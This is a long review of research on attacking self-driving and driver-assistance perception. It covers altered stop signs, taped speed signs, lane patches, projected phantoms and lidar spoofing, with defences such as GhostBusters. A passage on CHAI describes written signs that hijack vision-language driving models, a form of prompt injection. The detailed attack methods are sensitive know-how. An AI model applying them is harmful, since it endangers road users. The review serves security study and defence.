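Cars rely on detectors, which have to find a sign in a wide view of the street as well as label it. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that attacks on detectors would fail when the car is moving because the pattern looks different at every distance. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate a full-sized sign a few metres away, and ran a detector called YOLO on the photographs. With one of the stronger attacks, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at the shorter distance, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. The attack had almost no effect at the longer distance, where YOLO found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones.

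These patterns came from older methods that tune a change to one image. RP2 averages over many views, so the result did not show whether RP2 would work. In October 2017 the same four researchers tested RP2 directly in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran the RP2 team's videos through YOLO and through Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

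Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it to a standard width removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifier had an artificially steady view. A detector's boxes seldom fit an object exactly, so the pattern is shifted and stretched by the time the detector labels it. The RP2 classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where a few altered pixels have more effect, and unlike a detector, they could not use the sign's surroundings. The researchers claimed only that nobody had yet shown a printed pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

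In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) designed patterns to hide stop signs from the Faster R-CNN detector. They chose patterns that minimised the average stop-sign score the detector gave across frames from a dozen videos of approaches to stop signs. The patterns worked reliably when inserted digitally into other videos, but less reliably when printed. When the researchers drove past three printed signs, the detector easily found two. It missed the third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, though they thought poor contrast with a tree behind the sign might have contributed.

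In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) had clearer success against Faster R-CNN. They altered only the red part of a printed stop sign, so that people could still read the white lettering. In a car park, they placed each altered sign beside a real one and drove towards them at 5 to 15 mph, filming with a phone. The detector detected the real sign in every frame. It recognised the first altered sign as a stop sign in only one of 405 frames, and labelled it as a person in 190. It recognised the other two as stop signs in none of their 445 and 367 frames.

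The RP2 team announced stickers that fooled YOLO in a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), and explained the method the following year in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). To hide a stop sign, they replaced the loss in RP2 with the highest stop-sign probability that the detector gives to any box in the image. If that maximum falls below the detection threshold, the detector misses the sign. They also placed the sign at random positions and rotations during the search, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved within the image. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 63.5% of frames with two rectangular stickers and in 72.5% with a poster covering the whole sign.

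These videos began only 30 feet from the sign, a distance a car covers in 0.8 seconds at 25 mph. A car would normally need to recognise the sign well before that. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) extended the range to 25 metres. Their hiding attack disrupts the model's intermediate layers as well as its final output, and they trained it against the kinds of background where stop signs usually stand. For an appearing attack, they nested one pattern inside another, the inner for short distances and the outer for long ones. They filmed from a car at 6 and 30 km/h, again with a phone. The hiding attack, with stickers covering a fifth to a quarter of the sign, succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames, and the appearing attack succeeded in 63% to 81%.

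Printed patterns can fool detectors from a moving camera, so the objection no longer holds in general. But Lu and colleagues were right that this is harder than fooling a classifier. The successful patterns are large and easy to see, and they often fail on a different model. Eykholt and colleagues found that their stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames. Chen and colleagues showed photographs of their untargeted sign to seven other detectors, and six of them found a stop sign in all 15 pictures. Their "person" sign transferred better, and three of the seven missed it in most pictures. Transfer depends heavily on which model the attacker starts from. Zhao and colleagues had outdoor success rates of 58% to 78% with patterns designed on Faster R-CNN, but mostly below 20% with hiding patterns designed on a version of YOLO.

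Another, more practical objection comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with much less skill. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack a sign they should have. This is a good argument against treating a hidden stop sign as a new kind of danger. It applies less well to stickers that pass for graffiti, since people soon notice a bag but might leave graffiti alone for months. Being able to cope with a missing sign also doesn't help a car that misreads a speed limit or reports a stop sign where there is none.

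### Tape on a speed limit sign

In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* that it had changed the speed of a real car using only a strip of black tape. Technicians stuck the tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, according to Beene (2020) in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. A Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control began to accelerate.

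The cars were older Model S and Model X Teslas, which read signs with EyeQ3, a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's hardware by the time of the report. The Register (2020) wrote that McAfee tested only the older cars, while ITPro wrote that attempts on newer ones failed. ITPro also noted that over 40 million vehicles carried Mobileye technology, but that figure covers many products, so it doesn't show how many cars were vulnerable.

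This attack succeeded at the system level because the misreading changed what the car did, but it required the driver to double-tap a lever to turn on cruise control after the camera misread the sign. The researchers told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that collision avoidance might also help. In the test, the driver slowed the car safely. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. That assessment is reasonable for a car with this cruise control and an attentive driver, but not for a driverless car.

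### Tests on four commercial cars

An attack's success on one car is weak evidence about cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four of these five models they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

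One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The team chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models: the detector version of RP2, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues that had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car. They designed patterns for each attack on two publicly available detectors, Faster R-CNN and a newer version of YOLO, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector.

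None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. Against the models from the original papers, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones, or better. Wang and colleagues then set up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They ran each combination three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

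The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both signs, and no attack worked on that car's speed limit function. The attack of Jia and colleagues failed on all four cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other models.

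The original average is based mostly on the frames in which an attack fooled a research model, while the new one is based on the drives on which a car failed to display a sign. RP2's results show how poorly one predicts the other. Its stickers fooled a second research model in only 18.9% of outdoor frames, but one RP2 pattern kept a commercial car from displaying the sign on all three drives.

The risk is also more uneven than the average suggests. Four of the five functions resisted every pattern, but two of the six patterns worked on the fifth. An attacker could not have known in advance which two would work, since RP2 worked only when the team designed it on Faster R-CNN, and the attack of Zhao and colleagues worked only when the team designed it on YOLO. But someone with access to the same model of car could try all six, and the team's whole programme took a little over two hours per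 car.

Three failed runs are weak evidence that any one combination does not work. Wang and colleagues say they could not calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results did not vary, but an exact binomial calculation does not require variation. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of such tests. The case that these attacks seldom transfer therefore rests on the 84 failed runs across four cars.

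The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because the team added up the sales of all five brands, although it tested only four, and assumed that every car from a brand behaves like the one model tested.

Maps cannot explain why the attacks failed, because no map would include temporary signs on a car park roof. These cars had only their cameras to rely on, and most still read the altered signs correctly.

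### How cars remember a sign

One likely reason for the failures is that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. To test this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking usually keeps an object for at most about three seconds after last detecting it. These cars appeared to store the sign's position and delete it only after driving past.

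Memory makes a hiding attack harder, because one clear look at the sign is enough to defeat it. It makes an appearing attack easier, because the car needs to make only one mistake. Suppose the car has $n$ chances to recognise a sign on its approach, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $q$. If the chances are independent, then

$$P(\text{hiding succeeds})=q^{\,n},\qquad P(\text{appearing succeeds})=1-(1-q)^{n}.$$

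With $q=0.9$ and $n=20$, a hiding attack fools the model on nine attempts out of ten but succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. An appearing attack with the same $q$ is almost certain to succeed, because it fails only if all 20 attempts fail, which has probability $0.1^{20}$. A hiding attack needs a $q$ of about 0.97 to succeed even half the time over 20 attempts.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same sticker faces the same camera in the same sunlight throughout the approach, so a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the outcomes matched perfectly, both kinds of attack would succeed 90% of the time in this example. The true figure therefore lies between 12% and 90% for hiding, and between 90% and nearly 100% for appearing. Memory still favours the appearing attack, but by less than the formulas imply.

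Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version in which $q$ varies with distance. They divide the approach into stretches, measure the share of frames fooled in each, and multiply the results. The number of chances is $d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. They apply this to the three hiding attacks on stop signs, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

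| Hiding attack | Frames fooled, original model | Estimated success with sign memory | Frames fooled, six other models | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The result depends largely on the stretch where the attack is weakest. On its original model, RP2 fooled every frame between 25 and 30 metres but only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which gave the car a good chance to recognise the sign late. At a stop sign, however, late recognition may not leave enough room to stop. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres. If it first recognised the sign at 8 metres, these estimates would count the attack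 as a failure, but the car would still overrun the line.

Appearing attacks have much higher estimated success rates under the same method. The one by Zhao and colleagues has an estimated rate of 87.6% on its original model and 64.2% on the six others. These are predictions, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars. They still suggest that false signs, including the projected signs other researchers have used, deserve more attention than hidden ones.

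Driving slowly in the car park tests was the safe choice, but the formula suggests it may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than four seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and $q$ is 0.9, a hiding attack would succeed about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% of the time at 30 mph.

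Memory does not explain all the results either. None of the six patterns worked on the car without memory, which recognised only stop signs. Two patterns worked on another car even though it remembered stop signs, so they must have hidden the sign for almost the whole approach.

When an attack makes a car read one sign as another, as McAfee's tape did, the outcome depends on what the car does when its reading changes. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the car uses the last speed limit its camera reads before passing the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at the distance where the camera first reads the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which of these rules commercial cars follow.

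### Generated patterns and written commands

Newer attacks don't require searching for a pattern that fools a particular detector. In 2024 Sato and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the commercial tests, used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image matching a written description. They asked for stop signs without the features people rely on, such as the red colour, the octagonal shape or the word STOP. Detectors often reported stop signs in images that most people did not recognise as stop signs. The team then printed some of the images and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which recognised about three-quarters of them as stop signs.

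This attack can make a production car detect a stop sign that isn't there, without access to the detector's internals. It needs little more than a text prompt and a printer. It seems to work because detectors learn to rely on subtle patterns in pictures of stop signs, which people ignore but image generators reproduce. If the car remembers signs it has detected, one false detection during an approach could be enough. But the test covered only one model of car, and a car that recognises a false sign may not brake for it.

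Written commands may mislead experimental driving systems that use vision-language models. These models take images and text together and answer in words, for example by describing a scene and recommending a manoeuvre. They can read any writing in view and may follow it as an instruction. In late 2025, Burbano and colleagues published an attack of this kind called CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI"). It searches for wordings that change the model's decision, collects the effective ones, and uses another AI model to turn them into signs to place in the scene.

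The team tested CHAI on vision-language systems for driving, landing drones and tracking objects from the air. They also tested it on a small robotic vehicle, where it worked with a physical sign and a real camera. It has not been shown to work on a production car or a robotaxi.

The stickers in RP2 make a model misread a sign, whereas a CHAI sign works because the model reads it correctly. Better image recognition therefore would not help against CHAI, and might make the attack easier at a distance. Designers instead have to decide which writing may influence the car. A conventional sign detector is already protected because it can only choose from a fixed list of signs, which does not include a placard telling the car to turn left. Newer systems are more exposed the more control their designers give to the language model. An attacker can do less with a model that only describes unusual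 scenes for other software to check than with one that chooses the manoeuvre itself.

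## Painted and projected markings on the road

A car with lane keeping steers by road markings continuously, whereas it needs stop signs only at junctions. Researchers have used small stickers to lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane and a projected image of a person to make another Tesla brake. Most of the vehicle tests involved driver-assistance systems from 2018 to 2020, and the attack with the highest reported success rate has never been tested in full on a real road.

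### From an image to a steering command

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical lane-keeping system works. The software crops the front camera's image to the road surface, and a neural network marks points that probably lie on lane lines. The software fits curves to these points to form a left and a right line, plans a path midway between them, and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. The car then turns the steering wheel towards that angle at a limited rate, which was at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second in the cars that Sato and colleagues modelled.

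This limit protects the car against a single bad image. Even if one image caused the software to command a 90° turn, the wheel would move by at most 1.25° before the next image arrived. At 45 mph, that would shift the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

An error that persists is much more serious. If the wheel keeps turning at a steady rate, the sideways drift $y$ grows roughly with the cube of time $t$:

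$$y\approx\frac{v^2 r}{6L}\,t^3,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $L$ is the distance between its axles and $r$ is the rate at which the front wheels turn. With typical values for a family car at 45 mph, the limit of 0.25° per step allows a drift of about 9 centimetres in half a second and nearly 70 centimetres in a full second. An attacker therefore has to mislead the software over many consecutive images.

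Lane-keeping software normally corrects small errors as the car moves. If the car drifts to the right, both lane lines appear further to the left in the next image, and the software steers back. A false line can make the software steer towards the wrong path instead. As the car moves over, the camera shows more of the road on that side, and the wrong path can start to look like the middle of a proper lane. But the car's movement can also defeat an attack, because a pattern that works from the middle of the lane may fail once the car has moved half a metre.

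### Keen Security Lab's tests on Tesla Autopilot

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests by Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The team used a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. It had already found a way to break into the Autopilot computer, so it could feed altered images to the lane-detection network and inspect the output. An attacker would not need this access to the target car, because the markings affect it through its camera.

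The team first tried to hide a lane line from the car's lane recognition. In digital images, heavy noise over the left line made it disappear from the output, but fainter noise had almost no effect. The team then stuck patches around a real line, and the line vanished from the car's display. The team thought even the smallest patches that worked were too conspicuous for a driver to miss. It concluded that an attacker would struggle to use unobtrusive markings to disable lane recognition on a moving Tesla. It suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

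The researchers then reasoned that a network good at recognising damaged lines might also detect a line that was not there. When they drew three tiny squares on a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. They also put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, where the real lane lines stopped, and let the car cross with Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, switched on. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its right-hand line and veered left. Halfway across, it mistook the real line that should have been on its left for its right-hand line, and followed it into the oncoming lane.

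The team staged this scene at a junction where the car had no real lines to follow. They reported neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The researchers blamed the car's design, which based steering decisions entirely on the lanes its cameras detected. They argued that a car should ignore a false lane if it knows the lane leads into oncoming traffic.

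Tencent Keen Security Lab published its findings with a statement from Tesla. Tesla did not dispute the car's behaviour, but called the demonstration "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot" and added that drivers should always be prepared to do so. This answer is relevant to a supervised car, but it depends on the driver noticing the swerve in time.

Experts consulted for FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said the sticker demonstration fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. The stickers changed the car's path without any access to its computer, unlike another Keen demonstration, in which the team broke into the car's software and steered it with a gamepad. Tesla said it had already fixed the main vulnerability used in the gamepad demonstration.

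### How faint a false lane can be

In 2021 Jing, Tang and colleagues, including several Keen researchers, studied the same weakness more systematically in *Too Good to Be Safe*. They used the same car model and software version, so their work adds detail about that system but does not show whether later versions shared the problem.

They found where the Autopilot computer stored each camera image and the matching "lane image", a picture in which brighter pixels mean more confidence that a lane line is present. This let them add a marking to the camera image and observe its effect without knowing how the network worked. Formally this is a black-box attack, but it gave them far more feedback than an ordinary owner would get by watching the car. They scored each marking $x$ as

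$$S(x)=\frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)}.$$

The score is the network's total confidence over the pixels of the false lane, divided by the total extra brightness of the pixels in the marking. A high score therefore means that a faint marking produces a strong false lane.

The researchers had no access to the network's internals and could not compute a gradient, so they tried five search methods instead. Particle swarm optimisation worked best. It starts with a group of random markings and repeatedly adjusts each one towards the best that it and the group have found so far. In one image, a line 1 centimetre wide and 12 brightness levels lighter than the ground, on a scale of 255, produced a clear false lane. The method also worked in four other scenes, including an underground garage. The best score was 579 on clean, bright ground but 108 on dirty ground with other objects in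 view, so ordinary clutter gives some protection.

Jing and colleagues put narrow white stickers on real ground and recorded the lane image as the car approached. The network detected a false lane in both bright and dark conditions, though the signal weakened when they turned the sticker by 15° or 30°. They then repeated the junction test. At about 40 km/h, with nobody touching the controls, the car followed the false lane and ended up 5.1 metres off course in the oncoming lane. They describe one such run and give no success rate.

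Jing and colleagues calculated that this deviation took 0.918 seconds, and argued that a driver could not have prevented it because drivers need at least 1.2 seconds to react to something unexpected. That time is too short to be right, because a car travelling straight would need an average sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, and ordinary tyres cannot provide that much. In a brisk swerve, at 3 m/s², the car would take at least 1.8 seconds. A driver might therefore have had time to act, although the car would have been in danger well before it moved the full 5.1 metres.

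Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the attack could change the car's behaviour. It again stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan to fix the problem. Jing and colleagues suggest that the software could reject lines that are unusually thin or turn sharply, and could check the lane against oncoming traffic or satellite positioning. A stricter detector would also miss more real lines where the paint has worn away. Checking the lane against other information avoids this problem because the detector can stay sensitive.

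As with traffic signs, the appearing attack was easier than the hiding attack. On this Tesla, a thin strip was enough to create a line, but hiding one took conspicuous patches.

### The Dirty Road Patch

Both Tesla tests took place at junctions without lane lines. Sato and colleagues attacked lane keeping on marked roads, where it is meant to operate. Their Dirty Road Patch looks like a repaired section of road with pale grey stains. The stains are darker than the lane lines, and wherever the patch covers a real line, the same line appears on top, so a person still sees a normal lane.

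The target was openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 80 models of car. Because its code is public, this was a white-box attack. Sato and colleagues mainly tested version 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

Their main problem was that the patch moves the car, and the movement changes how the patch looks. They could not drive a real car again after each of the thousands of small changes that the search required, so they calculated what the camera would have recorded. In simplified notation,

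$$X_t=V(P,S_t),\qquad \tau_t=C(X_t,S_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=M(S_t,\tau_t).$$

Here $P$ is the patch and $S_t$ is the car's position, direction and speed at image $t$. The function $V$ produces the camera image $X_t$ by inserting the patch into a recording of the real road, then shifting and rotating the scene to match the car's new position. The lane-keeping software $C$ turns the image into a steering angle $\tau_t$. A simple model of car motion, $M$, gives the car's next position, and the calculation repeats.

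Sato and colleagues could not optimise the steering angle directly, because the software that calculates it does not provide a usable gradient. They instead searched for a patch that would bend the planned path as sharply as possible to one side, measured by summing the path's slope at many points across all the images. They also penalised bright stains to keep the patch inconspicuous.

The researchers tested the attack on 40 ten-second recordings of real drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. For each recording they designed one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car crossed the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of how long drivers take to react to a hazard. This required a drift of 73.5 centimetres on a highway or 28.5 centimetres on a local road.

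The attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios with the faintest stains, taking 0.90 seconds on average. It succeeded in every scenario at two settings with more visible stains, in slightly less time. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary version of the work, reported a shortest time of 1.3 seconds.

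Sato and colleagues also compared their patch with two simpler attacks that covered the same area of road. For the first, they optimised the pattern over many simulated views of a single image, without following the car's movement. For the second, they placed a straight white line where it was most effective.

| Length of patch | Dirty Road Patch | Pattern optimised on a single image | White line |
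|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Accounting for the car's movement mattered most for short patches. On marked roads, a short false white line had almost no effect on openpilot, so the success of a few stickers on the Tesla may have depended heavily on the lack of real lines at the junction.

The pattern may be inconspicuous, but the patch's size is a serious practical limitation. In the main tests it was 5.4 metres wide, wider than a standard highway lane, and 24 to 36 metres long. Sato and colleagues showed that an attack using eight smaller pieces could still succeed 93.8% of the time.

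### What Sato and colleagues tested physically

Sato and colleagues calculated the success rates above by editing the patch into recorded images and using a motion model to estimate where the car would have gone. They then tested parts of the attack in three other ways.

The researchers built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's camera device at it to test whether a printed patch would work through a real camera. The earlier calculation predicted a steering angle of 23.4° to the left, and the software output 24.5°. Without the patch, it output 0.9° to the right. The effect persisted under 12 levels of light, up to 1,210 lux, which the researchers compare to an overcast midday. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, so the test did not cover sunny conditions. The camera was also stationary, which avoids motion blur and vibration.

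In later simulator tests, a car running openpilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenes. The patch in these runs was 70 metres long, about twice the longest one in the main tests.

The third test used a real 2019 Toyota Camry at 28 mph, but with no patch on the road. Sato and colleagues fed the false lane lines from their simulation directly into openpilot while the car was driving. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, and touched none in ten runs without the attack. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same false lines. The car's collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency brakes never activated.

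Once openpilot had the wrong lane lines in this test, nothing later in the system prevented a collision, but the test does not show that a patch on a real road would produce those lines. It is also weak evidence about automatic braking, because the Camry might have braked for a real car. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, and carmakers design these brakes mainly for vehicles and people.

Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never drove a real car over a real patch, because they lacked access to a private test track and openpilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph. They tested each part of the attack separately, and in most cases it worked, but they would have missed any failure that appears only when the parts are combined.

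They also tried five ways of altering the camera image before lane detection to block the attack, such as blurring it or adding random noise. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Stronger settings stopped some attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no attack.

A detailed map is a more promising defence, because a patch cannot change the lane positions stored in it. Waymo's cars have such a map, but driver-assistance systems generally did not at the time. Even with a map, the software must allow for small errors in the car's estimated position, and a shift of less than 30 centimetres is enough for an attack on a local road.

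### Evidence from other lane detectors

When Sato and colleagues designed a patch on one of three versions of openpilot's lane-detection network and used it on another, it succeeded 63% of the time on average, far more than the 6.67% Wang and colleagues found when they tried sign attacks on commercial cars. But the three versions came from the same developer and the tests were digital, so the result is weak evidence of whether the patch would work on a Tesla or a Toyota's built-in system.

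In *WIP*, a short progress report from 2022, Sato and Chen wrote that researchers had not yet adequately studied whether attacks on one lane detector design also work on others, and they began testing four major types. In *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues (2024) use shadows to mislead lane detectors whose internals the attacker does not know, without placing anything on the road surface.

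The lane-keeping experiments on Teslas and openpilot described here all used systems from before 2025. The Tesla software dates from 2018, and Tesla has since moved to end-to-end networks. Such a network may not calculate separate lane lines, in which case the Dirty Road Patch, which works by bending those lines, would need a different method. A false marking could still affect the steering, but the older tests cannot show how much.

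### Projected people, lanes and signs

An attacker can also use light instead of paint. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) defines a "phantom" as a flat image that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object, such as a picture of a person projected onto the road or a traffic sign on an electronic billboard. Phantoms work because the recognition software judges objects largely by how they look in the camera image.

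The team tested Tesla's Model X with hardware versions 2.5 and 3, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that alerts drivers to hazards and reads signs. According to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020), the Model X braked suddenly for a projected person. When the researchers projected lane lines that veered across the road, the car moved towards the oncoming lane. Tesla declined to comment.

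Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks helps explain why projection can be so effective. In their analysis, a false object causes hard braking only if the system places it close to a moving car. This is difficult to achieve with some sensor attacks, but a projector can put a figure directly in the car's path.

Tesla's 2.5 hardware also used radar, according to Keen's paper, and a projection reflects no radar waves. The car braked anyway, so the missing radar signal evidently did not overrule the camera. Tesla may have chosen this deliberately, because real pedestrians reflect radar weakly and a car that braked only after radar detected them might hit someone. Lidar would be a better check, since it would measure only flat road where the projected person seemed to stand.

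Jing and colleagues object that phantoms work only in the dark and are easy for drivers to notice. This objection is reasonable for projections, which daylight washes out, but weaker for electronic billboards, which produce their own light and can show an image very briefly. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that an image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, while an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device. A driver could easily miss either image or take it for part of the advertisement.

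A camera taking ten pictures a second would record about four images of the longer phantom but only one or two of the shorter one. The difference may be because the Tesla needed more detections to agree before it accepted an object. Requiring even more detections would block brief phantoms but also delay the response to a real person who steps into the road.

The effect of a phantom sign could last much longer than the sign. Most of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept ordinary signs in memory. If a car does the same with a phantom sign on a billboard, the billboard could be showing an advertisement again by the time the car responds.

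Phantoms also leave nothing for an investigator to find. In the first version of their work, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) argued that attacks of this kind had not yet appeared outside research because they risked exposing the attacker. A projector on a drone or a hacked billboard would reduce that risk, since the attacker would not have to be at the scene. This is a plausible argument about opportunity, but it does not show that anyone wants to carry out such an attack.

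### A detector for phantoms

Nassi and colleagues also proposed a defence, GhostBusters, which checks each detected object before the car acts on it. Four small neural networks each examine one property of the object in the camera image (its reflected light, surroundings, surface or depth), and another model combines their results. For example, a road sign in the middle of an advertisement might have a realistic shape and colour but the wrong surroundings.

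The researchers report an AUC above 0.99 for the phantom detector, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen phantom a higher phantom score than a randomly chosen real object more than 99% of the time. With the threshold set so that it rejected no real objects in the test data, it caught 99.4% of phantoms. Adding it reduced the rate at which phantoms fooled seven road-sign detectors from between 81.2% and 99.7% to almost zero.

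These are strong results, and the method needs no extra sensor. But a detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some on the road. If a test included 3,000 real objects, for instance, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a rate of about one in a thousand, by the same $3/N$ rule that applies to crashes. A false alarm means that the car dismisses a real sign or person as a picture, which could be much more dangerous than braking for a phantom.

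The published accuracy of 99.4% was also measured on phantoms that were not designed to fool GhostBusters. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that pass all four of its checks and also fool the original recognition software. That should be harder than fooling the recognition software alone, but the published figure does not show how much harder.

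## False signals sent to lidar, radar, cameras and satellite positioning

Lidar can show that a projected pedestrian is only an image, but it can also register another laser's pulse as an echo if the pulse is strong enough and has the right wavelength. In 2015, researchers sent false echoes to a sensor a metre away. In 2025, a team reported hiding a pedestrian from the lidar on a car driving at 60 km/h. The lidar experiments described here used research vehicles, robots or standalone sensors, not commercial robotaxis.

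### How a false echo changes the point cloud

Lidar calculates the distance $d$ to a surface from the time $\Delta t$ between firing a laser pulse and receiving its echo:

$$d=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, and we divide by two because the pulse travels there and back. Each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance, so a wall 30 metres away returns an echo after 200 nanoseconds. If someone else's pulse arrives after 67 nanoseconds and is stronger than the real echo, the sensor records a point 10 metres away instead.

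Researchers call an appearing attack on lidar an injection attack, because it adds false points in the shape of an object such as a car. They call a hiding attack a removal attack, because false echoes replace the real ones from a pedestrian or vehicle, so its points move elsewhere and its shape disappears. False points can also mislead the software that locates the self-driving car by matching the point cloud to a map or to earlier scans.

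An attacker who wants to place points precisely has to know when the lidar will fire. In the 2015 attack, the device picked up the lidar's pulses and sent them back. It could respond only after a pulse had reached it, so its false points always appeared farther from the lidar than the device was. To make an object appear closer than the device, the attacker must send a pulse before the lidar's pulse arrives. Later attackers therefore watched the lidar's pulses, worked out its scanning pattern and predicted the next firing. To place a point to within 10 centimetres, they had to time their pulses to within about 0.7 nanoseconds.

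### Injection against Baidu's Apollo

In 2017 researchers used this kind of prediction to add about ten points to the scan of a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar that became the usual target for such work. Two years later, Cao and colleagues added about 60 and attacked the perception software in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that the researchers first found that false points alone seldom fooled Apollo's machine-learning detector. They then used knowledge of the detector's internals to search for an arrangement of points that it would classify as an obstacle, and reported a success rate of 75%. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle. The lidar was not on a moving car, and the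 effects on driving come from Apollo's simulator. In one simulated scenario, a car waiting at traffic lights stayed put because of the false obstacle.

A follow-up, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), described an attack that added 200 false points to the scan of the same type of sensor from 5 metres away, and no longer required knowledge of the detector's internals. A nearby vehicle typically accounts for about 2,000 points across 15° of the scan, while these early attack devices produced at most 200 points across less than 8°. The attacks worked because the detectors accepted very sparse objects, so they were good evidence of a flaw in the software but much weaker evidence that an attacker could imitate a car.

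### Nine lidars, old and new

Nearly all of this work used one model of lidar, which went on sale in 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) extended the research to nine models, three older and six newer. They presented the results at a security conference in 2024.

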